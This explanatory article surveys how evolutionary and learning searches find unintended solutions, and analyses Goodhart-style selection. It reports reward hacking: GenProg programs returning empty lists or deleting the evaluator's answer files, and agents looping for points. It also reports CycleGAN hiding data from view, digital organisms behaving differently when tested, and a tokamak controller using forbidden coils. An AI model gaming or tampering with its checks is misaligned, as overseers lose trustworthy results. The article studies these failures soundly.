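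The controller carried over successfully from the virtual room to the real one, but the paper reports no test on a second robot. The closest test was of damage, in which Thompson and colleagues reversed each of the 32 memory bits in turn. They found the controller quite robust but could not say how much of this was due to evolution and how much to the simple design. When they then made one harmful fault permanent, none of the existing population performed as well as the best had before, but ten more generations restored the old scores.

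A simulated experiment in the same paper gave more reason to doubt that evolved timing would transfer. Thompson and colleagues gave each of 100 simulated logic gates a fixed random delay of 1 to 5 nanoseconds and tried to evolve a slow oscillator. The best circuit after 40 generations produced about 4,000 pulses a second by combining fast signals of slightly different frequencies, much as two nearly matching musical notes produce a slow beat. When the researchers gave the gates new random delays, the circuit did no better than a random one. They expected evolution on real chips to exploit physical details in the same way, and it soon did so in the tone circuit.

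### Evolution in materio

Miller and Downing (2002), in *Evolution in Materio*, concluded that silicon was the wrong place to look for useful physical effects. They argued that engineers had perfected electronic components for conventional design, and that hardware evolution had been "abusing" them. They expected evolution to be more effective in a material with "a rich and complicated physics", and suggested using it to configure such materials directly, possibly at the level of molecules. The search would then be meant to exploit physical effects, as earlier experiments had done unintentionally, but researchers still would not choose which effect it used.

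Miller suggested liquid crystal, the material in flat displays, whose rod-like molecules line up together and respond to electric fields. *Evolution in Materio* (Harding, Miller and Rietman, 2006) describes an experiment that used the glass panel from an ordinary display. The panel had 64 contacts, each of which could connect to one of eight lines or to nothing. One line carried the input signal, one led to a recorder and one was grounded. The other five carried steady voltages between −10 and +10 volts. A candidate solution was a list of 64 connections and five voltages. Testing a generation of 40 candidates took about a minute, and runs stopped after 100 generations.

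The task was a version of Thompson's, with tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. The output was supposed to stay below 0.1 volts for the low tone and above it for the high one, and the score was the percentage of samples on the correct side. Some runs failed. In the successful run that Harding and colleagues show, the output was unstable, but most of the time it was high for one tone and low for the other.

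When Harding and colleagues reloaded the winning configuration onto the same panel, it failed to work, and the behaviour returned only after the population had evolved for another two or three generations. They could not tell whether the instability came from the liquid crystal or from another part of the apparatus. They assumed that the panel was filtering the tones through its capacitance and resistance, but said that more work was needed to prove that the liquid crystal was responsible at all.

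Other tasks gave mixed results. In *Evolution in Materio*, a shorter position paper with the same main title, Harding, Miller and Rietman report that liquid crystal steered a simulated robot around obstacles without hitting the walls. They found the tone task easier to solve in liquid crystal than on an FPGA. They also evolved logic gates, but these were slow and sometimes stopped working, and the paper advises against using liquid crystal for that purpose.

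*Evolutionary computation based on nanocomposite training*, a 2020 thesis from Durham University, mixed carbon nanotubes into liquid crystal and searched for voltages that would make the mixture sort data into classes. The thesis reports success on artificial data and on some real classification problems. It also found that the two search algorithms it compared changed the material's state differently during training, which affected how accurate and consistent the solutions were. In such a material, a solution can depend on earlier tests as well as on the final voltages.

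By 2026, evolution was one of several ways to make materials compute. In reservoir computing, a common alternative, researchers leave the material unchanged and train only a final stage that interprets its responses. *Directed evolution effectively selects for DNA based physical reservoir computing networks* (2025) combines the two by proposing a network of beads joined by DNA, in which the DNA sequences determine the connections. A laboratory could select the best-performing networks and evolve their DNA, but so far the selection has been done in simulation. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of physical neural computing, cites work on evolving granular materials and on training optical networks by measuring gradients, which show how each adjustment would change the error. The National Academies' *Frontiers of Materials That Learn* (2026) records an October 2025 workshop that included a session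 on physical and chemical systems that could support intelligent behaviour. These sources do not show that evolved materials can yet compete with ordinary chips in practice.

### The tokamak's other coils

Non-evolutionary searches also find physical solutions that nobody intended. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used it to control a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields.

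*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts what happened, based on a 2023 interview with Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers. The first successful controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible for a neural network. It did this partly by using magnetic coils intended for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new, but asked the team not to use it again because they feared it would eventually break the machine. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and the new version controlled the plasma without the strain.

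Unlike the evolved radio, the first controller did its task. It used magnetic fields from the extra coils to hold the plasma steady, which made it a useful demonstration, but the reward did not include wear on the reactor. The strategy was never a candidate for wider use, and the account gives no evidence of how it would have worked on another tokamak. The training method did carry over. Once the coils were off limits, it found an acceptable strategy on the same machine.

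The physicists could fix the problem easily because they already knew what the coils were for and why nobody should use them that way. Layzell could have stopped the NOT gate from using the oscilloscope just as easily, but only after discovering that such use was possible.

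## How do evolved programs and simulated creatures exploit the rules they are tested by?

The programmers of a simulation write both its physics and its scoring rule, so in principle they could find every loophole by reading their own code. In practice, they often discover a loophole only after a search has used it. Lehman and colleagues compiled the main written record of such cases in evolutionary computation, drawing on the work of more than 50 researchers. They think the most common surprise in the field is that a fitness function selects for something other than what the experimenter intended.

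### Falling instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, published a system for evolving virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. The search shaped both a creature's body and the network of simulated neurons that drove its joints. Sims hoped for creatures that walked or slithered, and scored each one by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. At first the search produced tall, rigid creatures that covered ground by falling over. Some went further by somersaulting as they fell.

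A rigid pole 10 metres tall shows why falling over scored so well. As it falls, its centre of mass moves from 5 metres above the ground to about 5 metres to one side. The fall takes about three seconds from a lean of five degrees. The pole then lies still, so a longer test gives it a lower average speed.

| Length of test | Average speed of the falling pole | Average speed of a slow walker |
|---|---|---|
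| 4 seconds | 1.25 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 10 seconds | 0.5 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 40 seconds | 0.125 m/s | 0.3 m/s |

The pole beats this walker in a 4-second or 10-second test but loses in a 40-second one, with the break-even point at about 17 seconds. A pole twice as tall moves its centre of mass twice as far, which raises the break-even point to 33 seconds. If creatures can keep growing, a longer test only raises the height they need to win by falling.

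Falling is even harder to beat in the first generations, when no creature walks well. A creature that shuffles at 1 centimetre per second would need a test of more than eight minutes to outscore the 10-metre pole. Long tests also take a lot of computing time. One of Sims's runs, with 300 creatures and 100 generations, took about three hours on a 32-processor computer, most of it spent on the simulated tests. Tests of 40 seconds would have extended the run to roughly half a day.

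Sims's better fix was to make each creature settle before the timing began, with friction and muscle forces switched off, until its centre of mass stopped sinking. A pole would already be on the ground when the test started, so it would score nothing, however short the test.

Peter Krcah of Charles University in Prague later built on Sims's work and tried to evolve creatures that jumped as high as possible. The first fitness function measured the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. It produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but it occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah therefore changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and whichever block had started lowest, so that a tower standing still would score zero.

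Some of the new scores were nearly ten times higher. Krcah watched the creatures and found that the best was a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The new rule had removed the reward for standing tall, but a tall creature could still score well without jumping.

### Walking without feet

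In 2015 Cully and colleagues published a method that lets a six-legged robot recover from a broken leg or motor in under two minutes. The robot tries gaits from a large library that an evolutionary search has built in simulation. The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, groups gaits by the share of time each foot touches the ground and keeps the fastest gait it can find in each group. If each foot's share were divided into five bands, for example, there would be 15,625 groups.

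The team assumed that one combination would stay empty, the one in which all six feet touch the ground 0% of the time. The search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, feet in the air. (The scoring ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position did not count against it.)

The robot moved quickly with its feet off the ground, as that combination required, so the solution needed no repair. Lehman and colleagues list it among the legitimate solutions. The team had wrongly believed that nothing could meet the requirement. A gait that needs no feet might even be useful to a damaged robot.

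A two-legged robot in another simulation did something very similar. Researchers who train simulated humanoids usually end a trial as soon as the torso drops below a set height, to avoid spending time on robots that have already fallen. Batra and colleagues (2024) removed this rule to see what other gaits would appear. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm, which also searched for varied gaits, found a humanoid that fell over immediately and slid along on its hips, with its hands in the air and its feet barely touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues, who collected this story, compare it with the elbow-walker, but they call it an exploit and list it among weaknesses in the environment, so any count of exploits depends on who classifies the cases.

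### Repairs that passed the tests

GenProg uses genetic programming to fix faulty software. According to GenProg's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, each candidate is a sequence of edits to the program's source code, and candidates that pass more tests get higher fitness. The tests are a proxy for the real goal, a working program.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. People who write such tests usually have human programmers in mind, and no human programmer would offer this as a repair. Checking that the output also contained the same numbers as the input would have ruled it out.

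In other repair experiments, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although the researchers could see they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks if it found no file to compare with, so the other candidates' scores rose too. This program was able to damage the evaluator itself, rather than exploit a gap in a test as the empty list had, because it had permission to change files the evaluator relied on.

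A third project limited each candidate's processor time to stop programs from running forever. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them. Lehman and colleagues report that in all these projects the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions. The researchers had to see each loophole in use before they could close it. Language models that write programs have since found many more loopholes.

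### Free energy from simulated physics

A physics simulator advances time in small steps. At each step it calculates the forces, moves every object a little and checks for collisions, so it does not detect anything that would have happened between two checks.

Cheney and colleagues ran into this problem when they evolved soft robots, made of small cells of different materials, to move across the ground. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. The search produced robots of only a few cells, whose lowest cells could sink into the ground during a long time step before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed those cells out with an upward force, which gave the robot energy that its muscles had not supplied. Repeated pushes made the robot vibrate and drift quickly along.

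Suppose a cell is moving downward at 1 metre per second. It can sink 1 millimetre into the ground in a step of a thousandth of a second, or 1 centimetre in a step ten times as long. If the corrective force acts like a spring, its energy grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can release 100 times as much energy. A body with few cells therefore had an advantage, even though it left little room for muscles. Cheney and colleagues increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how step length was calculated.

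Sims had met similar problems. The first version of the simulator calculated motion by a simple method that was accurate enough at ordinary speeds but not at very high ones. Some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Others, evolved for jumping, knocked two corners of their own bodies together in a way that triggered a collision error and threw them into the air. After Sims fixed these bugs, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

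Another bug appeared in 1997, when Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. A good solution had to stop the aircraft without overstressing the cable, the airframe or the pilot. Feldt expected finding one to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

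Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The programs were creating forces too large for the computer to store. A number that exceeds the space set aside for it can roll over to zero, as a car's odometer does. A 16-bit counter, for example, holds values from 0 to 65,535, so 65,536 becomes 0. The simulator therefore sometimes recorded zero force, which it treated as zero stress and gave a perfect score. Feldt later proposed using evolution deliberately to find bugs and to clarify what software is required to do. Lehman and colleagues credit this work with helping to start the field of search-based software engineering.

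### The sequel

*AI Finds A Way*, which Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026, extends the collection from evolutionary computation to machine learning as a whole. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both papers. The sequel has 26 cases from the work of over 100 researchers. Ten come from published papers, interviews and online posts. The paper counts the other 16 as newly documented, though at least two of them add new details to cases that were already partly public. Most of the 26 involve reinforcement learning or language models.

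Some of the cases are discoveries rather than exploits. In one, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that searched for arrangements of laboratory equipment to produce entangled photons. Krenn assumed that two sources that could each produce photon pairs in three states would give at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. The program found an arrangement with ten. It had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn did not know about and that nobody had applied to entanglement before.

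Many of the newer exploits resemble the older ones. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red* and, to encourage exploration, rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. The agent stayed in the starting town, in front of animated water, flowers and wandering characters, because their movements kept producing new screens. It moved on after Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new.

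In the battle game *StarCraft II*, agents earned rewards for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some shields grow back, so the agents let their enemies recover and then damaged them again. In other runs without this reward, the agents left the area in which the researchers' software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought the battle for them. The researchers had to change what happened at the boundary.

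A case from the dungeon game *NetHack* suggests that a test can look sound only because no search has been strong enough to find its flaw. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, located between the fourth and ninth levels. An agent trained by Klissarov and colleagues (2024) succeeded 40% of the time, an unprecedented rate, but without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, so every monster's appearance changed at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code counted this as success. Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole in the same environment. The researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more deeply, using rewards derived from a language model's evaluation of what counts as progress in the game.

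Dharna and colleagues mostly left out staged tests, in which researchers set up a situation to see whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone. Nearly all their cases, like those in the first collection, come from people who were trying to do something else.

### What a collection of stories can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, and a detailed one can show how. The arithmetic of the falling pole holds however many creatures Sims saw fall. A case can also disprove a claim that something is impossible, as the elbow-walker did.

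Understanding these exploits depends on accurate accounts, and first-hand ones are the most reliable. Lehman and colleagues set out to replace oral tradition with a fact-checked record, but even a careful collection can oversimplify an experiment. Their account of the tone circuit was second-hand, since its designer, Thompson, was not a co-author. It says the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, but Thompson's own tests found just occasional errors at other temperatures.

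Like the first collection, the sequel cannot show how often exploits happen, because that would require counting all the runs, including the unremarkable ones. It gathered stories through a call for surprising behaviour, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and by approaching researchers who seemed likely to have a good story. Twelve of the 26 cases are listed under reward hacking, but this does not show what proportion of machine-learning projects run into it.

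Lehman and colleagues nevertheless infer that surprise is common in digital evolution, and Dharna and colleagues describe creativity and even mischief as the rule for AI agents. The stories come from too many laboratories to blame easily on a few careless people. But if one run in 200 produced a notable exploit, a laboratory that did 500 independent runs would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one. Almost every experienced researcher could then have a story to tell, even if such exploits were rare.

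There are surely more cases than have been published. Lehman and colleagues attribute this partly to surprise being subjective, which many scientists consider out of place in a research paper. The surprising behaviour also tended to be irrelevant to the question under study, or an obstacle to answering it. By convention, papers present only the final, successful experiments, and reviewers often penalise authors who depart from this. Dharna and colleagues report that researchers in the rest of machine learning also pass these stories on informally, and add that scientists and regulators can't easily cite them. These explanations are based on the researchers' experience, not on a survey. Lehman and colleagues also overstate the gap when they say the phenomenon is absent from the academic literature, since they cite a 1999 paper about evolutionary algorithms as "fitness function debuggers".

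Researchers also can't report exploits that they never notice. They noticed several of the cases above because the scores looked suspicious. Krcah's jumpers improved nearly tenfold, Feldt's brakes were almost perfect from the start, and a whole group of broken programs got full marks at once. An exploit that added 5% to a score would have looked like ordinary progress. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly as well as read the scores. To estimate how often exploits occur, a team would need to inspect a random sample of winners from all its runs, whatever their scores. Even that might miss some cases, since both collections describe an experiment by Wilke and colleagues (2001) in which digital organisms evolved to behave differently when tested.

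## Why does selecting on results alone produce solutions no designer intended?

An evolutionary search copies the candidates that score best, without any information about how they got their scores. This causes most of the unexpected solutions in hardware and simulation. They are also more likely because engineers restrict their designs in ways that a search does not need to, fitness functions leave out requirements that people take for granted, and most tasks have more high-scoring solutions than anyone would think of.

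### The score carries no record of the method

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. According to Lehman and colleagues, each network encountered the objects several times and received a reward or punishment for eating them. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible every generation, so that evolution could not build in the answers. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could get every answer right by eating every other object. Randomizing the order of the objects solved the problem.

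A network that recognised food and one that simply alternated its responses would have given the same answers, so selection could not favour the first. The second was also easier to build. Lehman and colleagues think exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. GenProg's empty list, which passed a test for sorted output, is an extreme case.

Selecting on results alone can also produce strange but legitimate solutions. Thompson says that evolution shaped the tone circuit by its overall behaviour "and on no other criterion". An engineer reviewing the candidates would have objected to the feedback loops and the missing clock, but the fitness function measured only the output voltage.

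### Constraints that only human designers need

Thompson argues that a person designing the tone circuit on paper would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it, and would have to consider them all at every stage. That is impractical, so designers break a system into parts they can understand, restrict how the parts affect one another, and use the finished parts as building blocks for the next level. Someone designing a calculator chip can then use an adding circuit without thinking about its transistors.

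The restrictions save a lot of work. A 10 by 10 block of cells has 180 pairs of neighbours, and Thompson's experiment used only the wires between neighbours. Heat, shared power lines or stray fields could in principle link any of the 4,950 possible pairs. Thompson and colleagues call the usual strategy "Divide and Conquer" and point out that it depends on the parts interacting very little. Some complex systems have no such parts, or none that anyone can easily see.

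Evolution doesn't need these restrictions because it tries each circuit and measures the result, rather than working out in advance what the circuit will do. Nothing in the search enforced the designer's rule that parts interact only through their connections, so the tone circuit could include gray cells that affected it without any wired path to its output.

Software has layers too, and an evolved program can depend on details of a lower layer that a programmer would normally ignore. Babak Hodjat evolved a program to forward a selected input signal, and the result seemed to have too few rules to do the job. His team suspected a scoring bug and tested every possible case, but the program was right each time. According to Lehman and colleagues, it relied on the order in which the underlying logic engine evaluated its rules, so part of the computation happened in the engine.

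Thompson's argument explains why a search can reach designs that engineers would not consider, but it doesn't establish that those designs are better. Thompson claims that the tone circuit uses much less silicon than a human designer would need, but concedes that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". Engineers can impose their usual constraints on a search, for example by making every signal wait for a clock.

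### Requirements that nobody writes down

People also know things about a task that they never put into the fitness function. Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as the likely best designs from an earlier, non-evolutionary optimisation. It met all the formal specifications, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

William Punch and a group of physicists used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The fitness function was an energy model that the physicists had checked thoroughly. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

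In a third case, Marc Schoenauer used evolutionary search to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. The resulting layouts scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept them.

Lehman and colleagues conclude that fitness functions often omit experts' implicit knowledge, because some solutions are so ridiculous that experts never think to exclude them. A human lens designer does not need to be told that the lens should fit in a room. Punch's case shows why it is hard to write all such requirements down, since each correction covered only the violation that the physicists had just seen. The reward for the tokamak controller similarly left out wear on the reactor.

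### Small steps and neutral mutations

Human designers usually work towards a finished design, but in an evolving population each new design only has to survive selection, so the intermediate designs can look unlike anything an engineer would draw.

Kenneth Stanley saw this on Picbreeder, a website where users evolve pictures by choosing which ones to breed. He was breeding from a picture that resembled an alien face when the eyes moved down and began to look like wheels. A little more selection turned it into a car, although someone trying to make a car would be very unlikely to start with an alien face.

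Some changes, which biologists call neutral mutations, do not affect the score but can make later improvements possible. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a two-bit string that scores 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Changing 00 to 01 does not raise the score, but one more change can then produce 11. If each bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping per generation, a single line of descent that can pass through 01 and 10 takes about 2,000 generations on average to get from 00 to 11. If those intermediate strings were fatal, both bits would have to flip at once, which would take about a million generations.

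Longer strings can have enormous networks of neutral steps. *toyLIFE* (2014), which presents a simplified model of how genes produce traits, describes such networks as often crossing the whole space of possible genomes, so that almost any trait is only a few mutations away from any other. Most of this knowledge comes from models of molecules such as RNA, so it may not hold for every encoding that engineers use. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) applies the same idea to evolved programs. Programs with equal scores form a network, where a few "portal" programs are one mutation away from a better score.

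Thompson set the mutation rate for the tone circuit using Inman Harvey's theory of how a search can use such paths. The rate should be high enough for a population of closely related designs to spread along them, but low enough to keep the best design found so far. A search like this can change its designs a lot without visible progress, as Layzell's search for a NOT gate did for about 2,000 generations before it suddenly produced one that worked.

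### Many designs with the same score

Designers usually have one or two solutions in mind, but selection keeps any that score well. Peter Bentley evolved tables by rewarding a flat top, stability under a load and low weight. The search found the usual four-legged table, but also one with a small, heavy base and one with a flat base and a weight inside.

If a task has many kinds of solution, a search is likely to find a common kind first. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. In the textbook solution, each wheel's speed depends on the light sensor on the opposite side, so the robot keeps turning towards the light. Many of the evolved robots instead spun in lopsided loops that gradually took them there. Watson and Ficici found that an extremely large part of the search space produced spinning, and only a tiny part had the delicate balance of settings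 that the textbook solution needed. If 10,000 settings made a robot spin its way to the light and ten produced the textbook behaviour, a blind search would find spinning first about 999 times in 1,000.

The common solution can have advantages. The spinning robots coped better with differences between individual machines and got stuck in corners less often than the textbook robots. They also still worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook robots could not correct their course quickly enough.

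### The score as value plus error

A simple model shows why selection tends to favour exploits whenever they are available. It treats each candidate's score as the sum of two parts:

score = intended value + error

The error includes measurement noise and anything else that changes the score without changing the value. A pure exploit has a large positive error and little value. Because either value or error can raise a candidate's score, the winner tends to be unusually high in both, even if the average error across all candidates is zero.

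How the two parts share the winner's score depends on how much each of them varies. If they are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the split:

expected value = average value + (score − average score) × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

Var is variance, a measure of spread. If the variances are equal, half of any score above the average is error. The table applies this to the best of many random candidates. In the table, both parts of the score have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the figures are rounded.

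| Candidates tried | Winner's score | Winner's value | Winner's error | Highest value among all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 250,000 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The larger search finds a better candidate, but the error in the winning candidate's score grows as much as its true value, so the score rises by twice the real improvement. Selecting for the score is still worthwhile under these assumptions.

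Most candidates gain nothing from a loophole, but a few may gain an enormous amount, so the gains from exploits don't follow a bell curve. In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, an evolved player found a bug that raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. If one of the 250,000 candidates in the table had an error of 20, it would win regardless of its value, so its expected value would be 0, the same as for a candidate picked at random.

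Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value does, the average value of the selected candidates falls back to that of the whole population as the score needed for selection rises. If the error is independent but its tail is light enough, the average value keeps rising for as long as better candidates exist.

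Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows how much depends on the tail of the measure's errors, even when the measure looks excellent. Suppose score and value have a correlation of 0.99 across all candidates. If the errors are normally distributed, the paper's rough formula implies that higher scores still go with higher value even among the top one in 50 billion. If the errors are thick-tailed, selecting fewer than the top 14% can already be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. An evolutionary run that returns one candidate out of 250,000 is far more selective than a 1% cutoff.

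Testing a fitness measure on ordinary candidates may give no warning that it will fail on unusual ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of failure "extremal" and distinguishes it from the mild "regressional" effect in the table. It describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate because the measure breaks down sharply outside the familiar range. Krcah's first fitness function was a reasonable measure of jumping for creatures 15 cm tall, but it failed when the search produced towers.

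The model assumes that error and value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. It probably did not hold for Krcah's later creatures, since the long, thin pole that raised their scores would also have made them poor jumpers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption. In one of its examples, large errors occur with low values, so maximising the score minimises the value. A lighter error tail makes the value fall faster in this example, so a light tail is not always a safeguard.

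Capping the score prevents runaway errors, but an exploit can still reach the maximum. In GenProg, the maximum score meant passing every test, and a program that returned an empty list passed them all. Such an exploit ties with a genuine solution, so the result may depend on which one the search finds first.

### How the size of the search matters

A search can select an exploit only if it finds one. If a fraction p of all candidates are exploits, the chance of finding at least one in n random trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses a hypothetical p of one in 100,000.

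| Random candidates tried | Chance of meeting at least one exploit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 250,000 | 92% |

If one candidate in 100,000 exploits a loophole, an engineer who builds ten prototypes will almost never build one that does, but a search with 250,000 trials, roughly the number in Thompson's run, has a 92% chance of producing at least one. Closing nine out of ten loopholes, so that only one candidate in a million is an exploit, would cut that chance to 22%, but a run ten times as long would raise it back to 92%. One exploit can be enough, because many algorithms, including Thompson's, always carry the best candidate over to the next generation.

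This calculation leaves out how selection guides the search. Most candidates in an evolutionary run are slight variants of earlier winners, so 250,000 tests cover much less of the space than 250,000 random draws would. A search may never come near an exploit that is far from anything else that scores well.

Guidance can also lead the search to an exploit if partial versions of the exploit earn partial credit. A slightly taller creature falls slightly further, so Sims's search could reach its toppling towers by small improvements. Similarly, a small reward for copying the input stalled Thompson's search until he corrected the scoring rule. The true chance of finding an exploit can therefore be much higher or lower than the table suggests, depending on how similar designs score.

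### Is evolution special?

The score-plus-error model isn't specific to evolution, and other optimisers produce similar exploits. Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, let a simulated two-legged walker adjust the size of its legs while it learned to walk. When each dimension could change by at most 75%, the method found good walkers, generally with longer, thinner legs. Without that limit, it found an extremely tall walker that reached the exit by falling over, as Sims's creatures might have done. The hip-sliding humanoid of Batra and colleagues likewise resembles the elbow-walking robot.

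Neither case is a clean comparison, because both methods borrow from evolution. Ha's algorithm scores 192 candidates at a time and shifts the next batch towards the better ones. Ha notes the algorithm's connection with evolution strategies, a branch of evolutionary computation. The humanoid's algorithm, described in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), combines reinforcement learning with a search method that, like MAP-Elites, looks for varied solutions.

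Dharna and colleagues describe cases further from evolution. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, a reinforcement-learning agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

CycleGAN, an image-translation system, learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's settings in the direction that reduces its error. It had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then turn those maps back into photographs that matched the originals. A plain map lacks the detail to do this, so the network learned to encode the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. One patch of map looked solid gray but contained the information the network needed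 to redraw the black dots on a white roof.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is not specific to one kind of algorithm. Their cases support this but cannot show whether all optimisers find exploits equally often. To test that, researchers would have to run several methods on the same task, with the same evaluator and number of trials.

Evolution differs from gradient descent in what it can search. Gradient descent relies on calculating how a small change in each setting would affect the error. Evolution needs only a score, so it can work on configuration bits, program code and physical equipment that nobody has modelled. This is how Layzell's searches came to use an oscilloscope and a soldering iron. Ha's method also learns from scores alone, but it only adjusts the values of a set of numbers chosen in advance.

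Evolution can also change a candidate's structure. Ha's method could only resize a body's existing parts, so his walker always had two legs, however tall it grew, whereas Sims's search produced new kinds of body. Krcah's search could put a few large blocks on top of a pole, and genetic programming can add an instruction that deletes a file. This freedom allows more useful designs but also more exploits. Ha suggests this may be why later researchers restricted the body shapes their searches could use.

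Finally, a population can preserve alternatives, such as the relative that replaced Thompson's best string on a new part of the chip. MAP-Elites protects alternatives further by having each gait compete only within its own group, so the elbow-walker could survive even if it was slower than every ordinary gait. But selection for a single score can quickly fill a population with close relatives of one winner, leaving few alternatives.

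## What changes when a language model writes the mutations?

In classical genetic programming, the changes to each program are random. Newer systems use a large language model, trained on vast amounts of text and code, to write the changes instead. Scoring and selection work as before. Google DeepMind built the two best-known systems, FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve. Both have produced new mathematics and useful software, often in code that people can read. AlphaEvolve has also found loopholes that random changes would be very unlikely to find.

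### FunSearch and the cap set problem

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) tested FunSearch on the problem of finding the largest possible cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Mathematicians know the exact size of the largest cap set only up to n = 6.

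For n = 8 there are 6,561 possible lists. The researchers wrote a fixed program, called a skeleton, that starts with an empty collection and repeatedly adds the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. FunSearch evolved only the function that assigns the priorities. At first this function gave every list the same priority. If ties go to the list that comes first in numerical order, the skeleton then collects exactly the 2^8 = 256 lists made of 0s and 1s. (Any list containing a 2 forms a forbidden trio with two lists already chosen, one with its 2s changed to 0s and one with its 2s changed to 1s.) A better priority function changes the order so that more lists fit.

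Each round has four steps:

1. The database picks two earlier priority functions, favouring high scores and short code.
2. The system puts both into a prompt as versions 0 and 1, with the worse one first, and adds an empty heading for version 2.
3. The language model writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and counts the lists. The database stores the function and its score, unless the function ran too long or gave an invalid result.

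The database keeps several separate populations, called islands, so that one early success cannot take over all of them. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. Within an island, programs with the same scores on every test form a cluster, and the chance of picking a cluster with score s is proportional to exp(s/T). The temperature T sets how strongly selection favours high scores. A one-point lead makes a cluster 2.7 times as likely to be picked when T is 1, and 55 times as likely when T is 0.25.

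FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists for n = 8, larger than any known before and twice the size of the one the starting function gives. Only four of 140 runs found it, and the paper's results took on the order of a million samples from the model.

### From one function to whole files

FunSearch evolved a single function of up to about 20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that can evolve files of several hundred lines in any programming language, and typically needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. The user supplies a starting program, marks the blocks that may change and writes the evaluator. A prompt then gives the model the current program, some other good programs and their scores. It can also include instructions or research papers.

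The model replies with a set of edits, each pairing an exact passage from the current program with its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and tests the result. To save time, it can start with easy tests and drop weak candidates before running harder tests. Its database combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, the algorithm that kept the elbow-walking robot.

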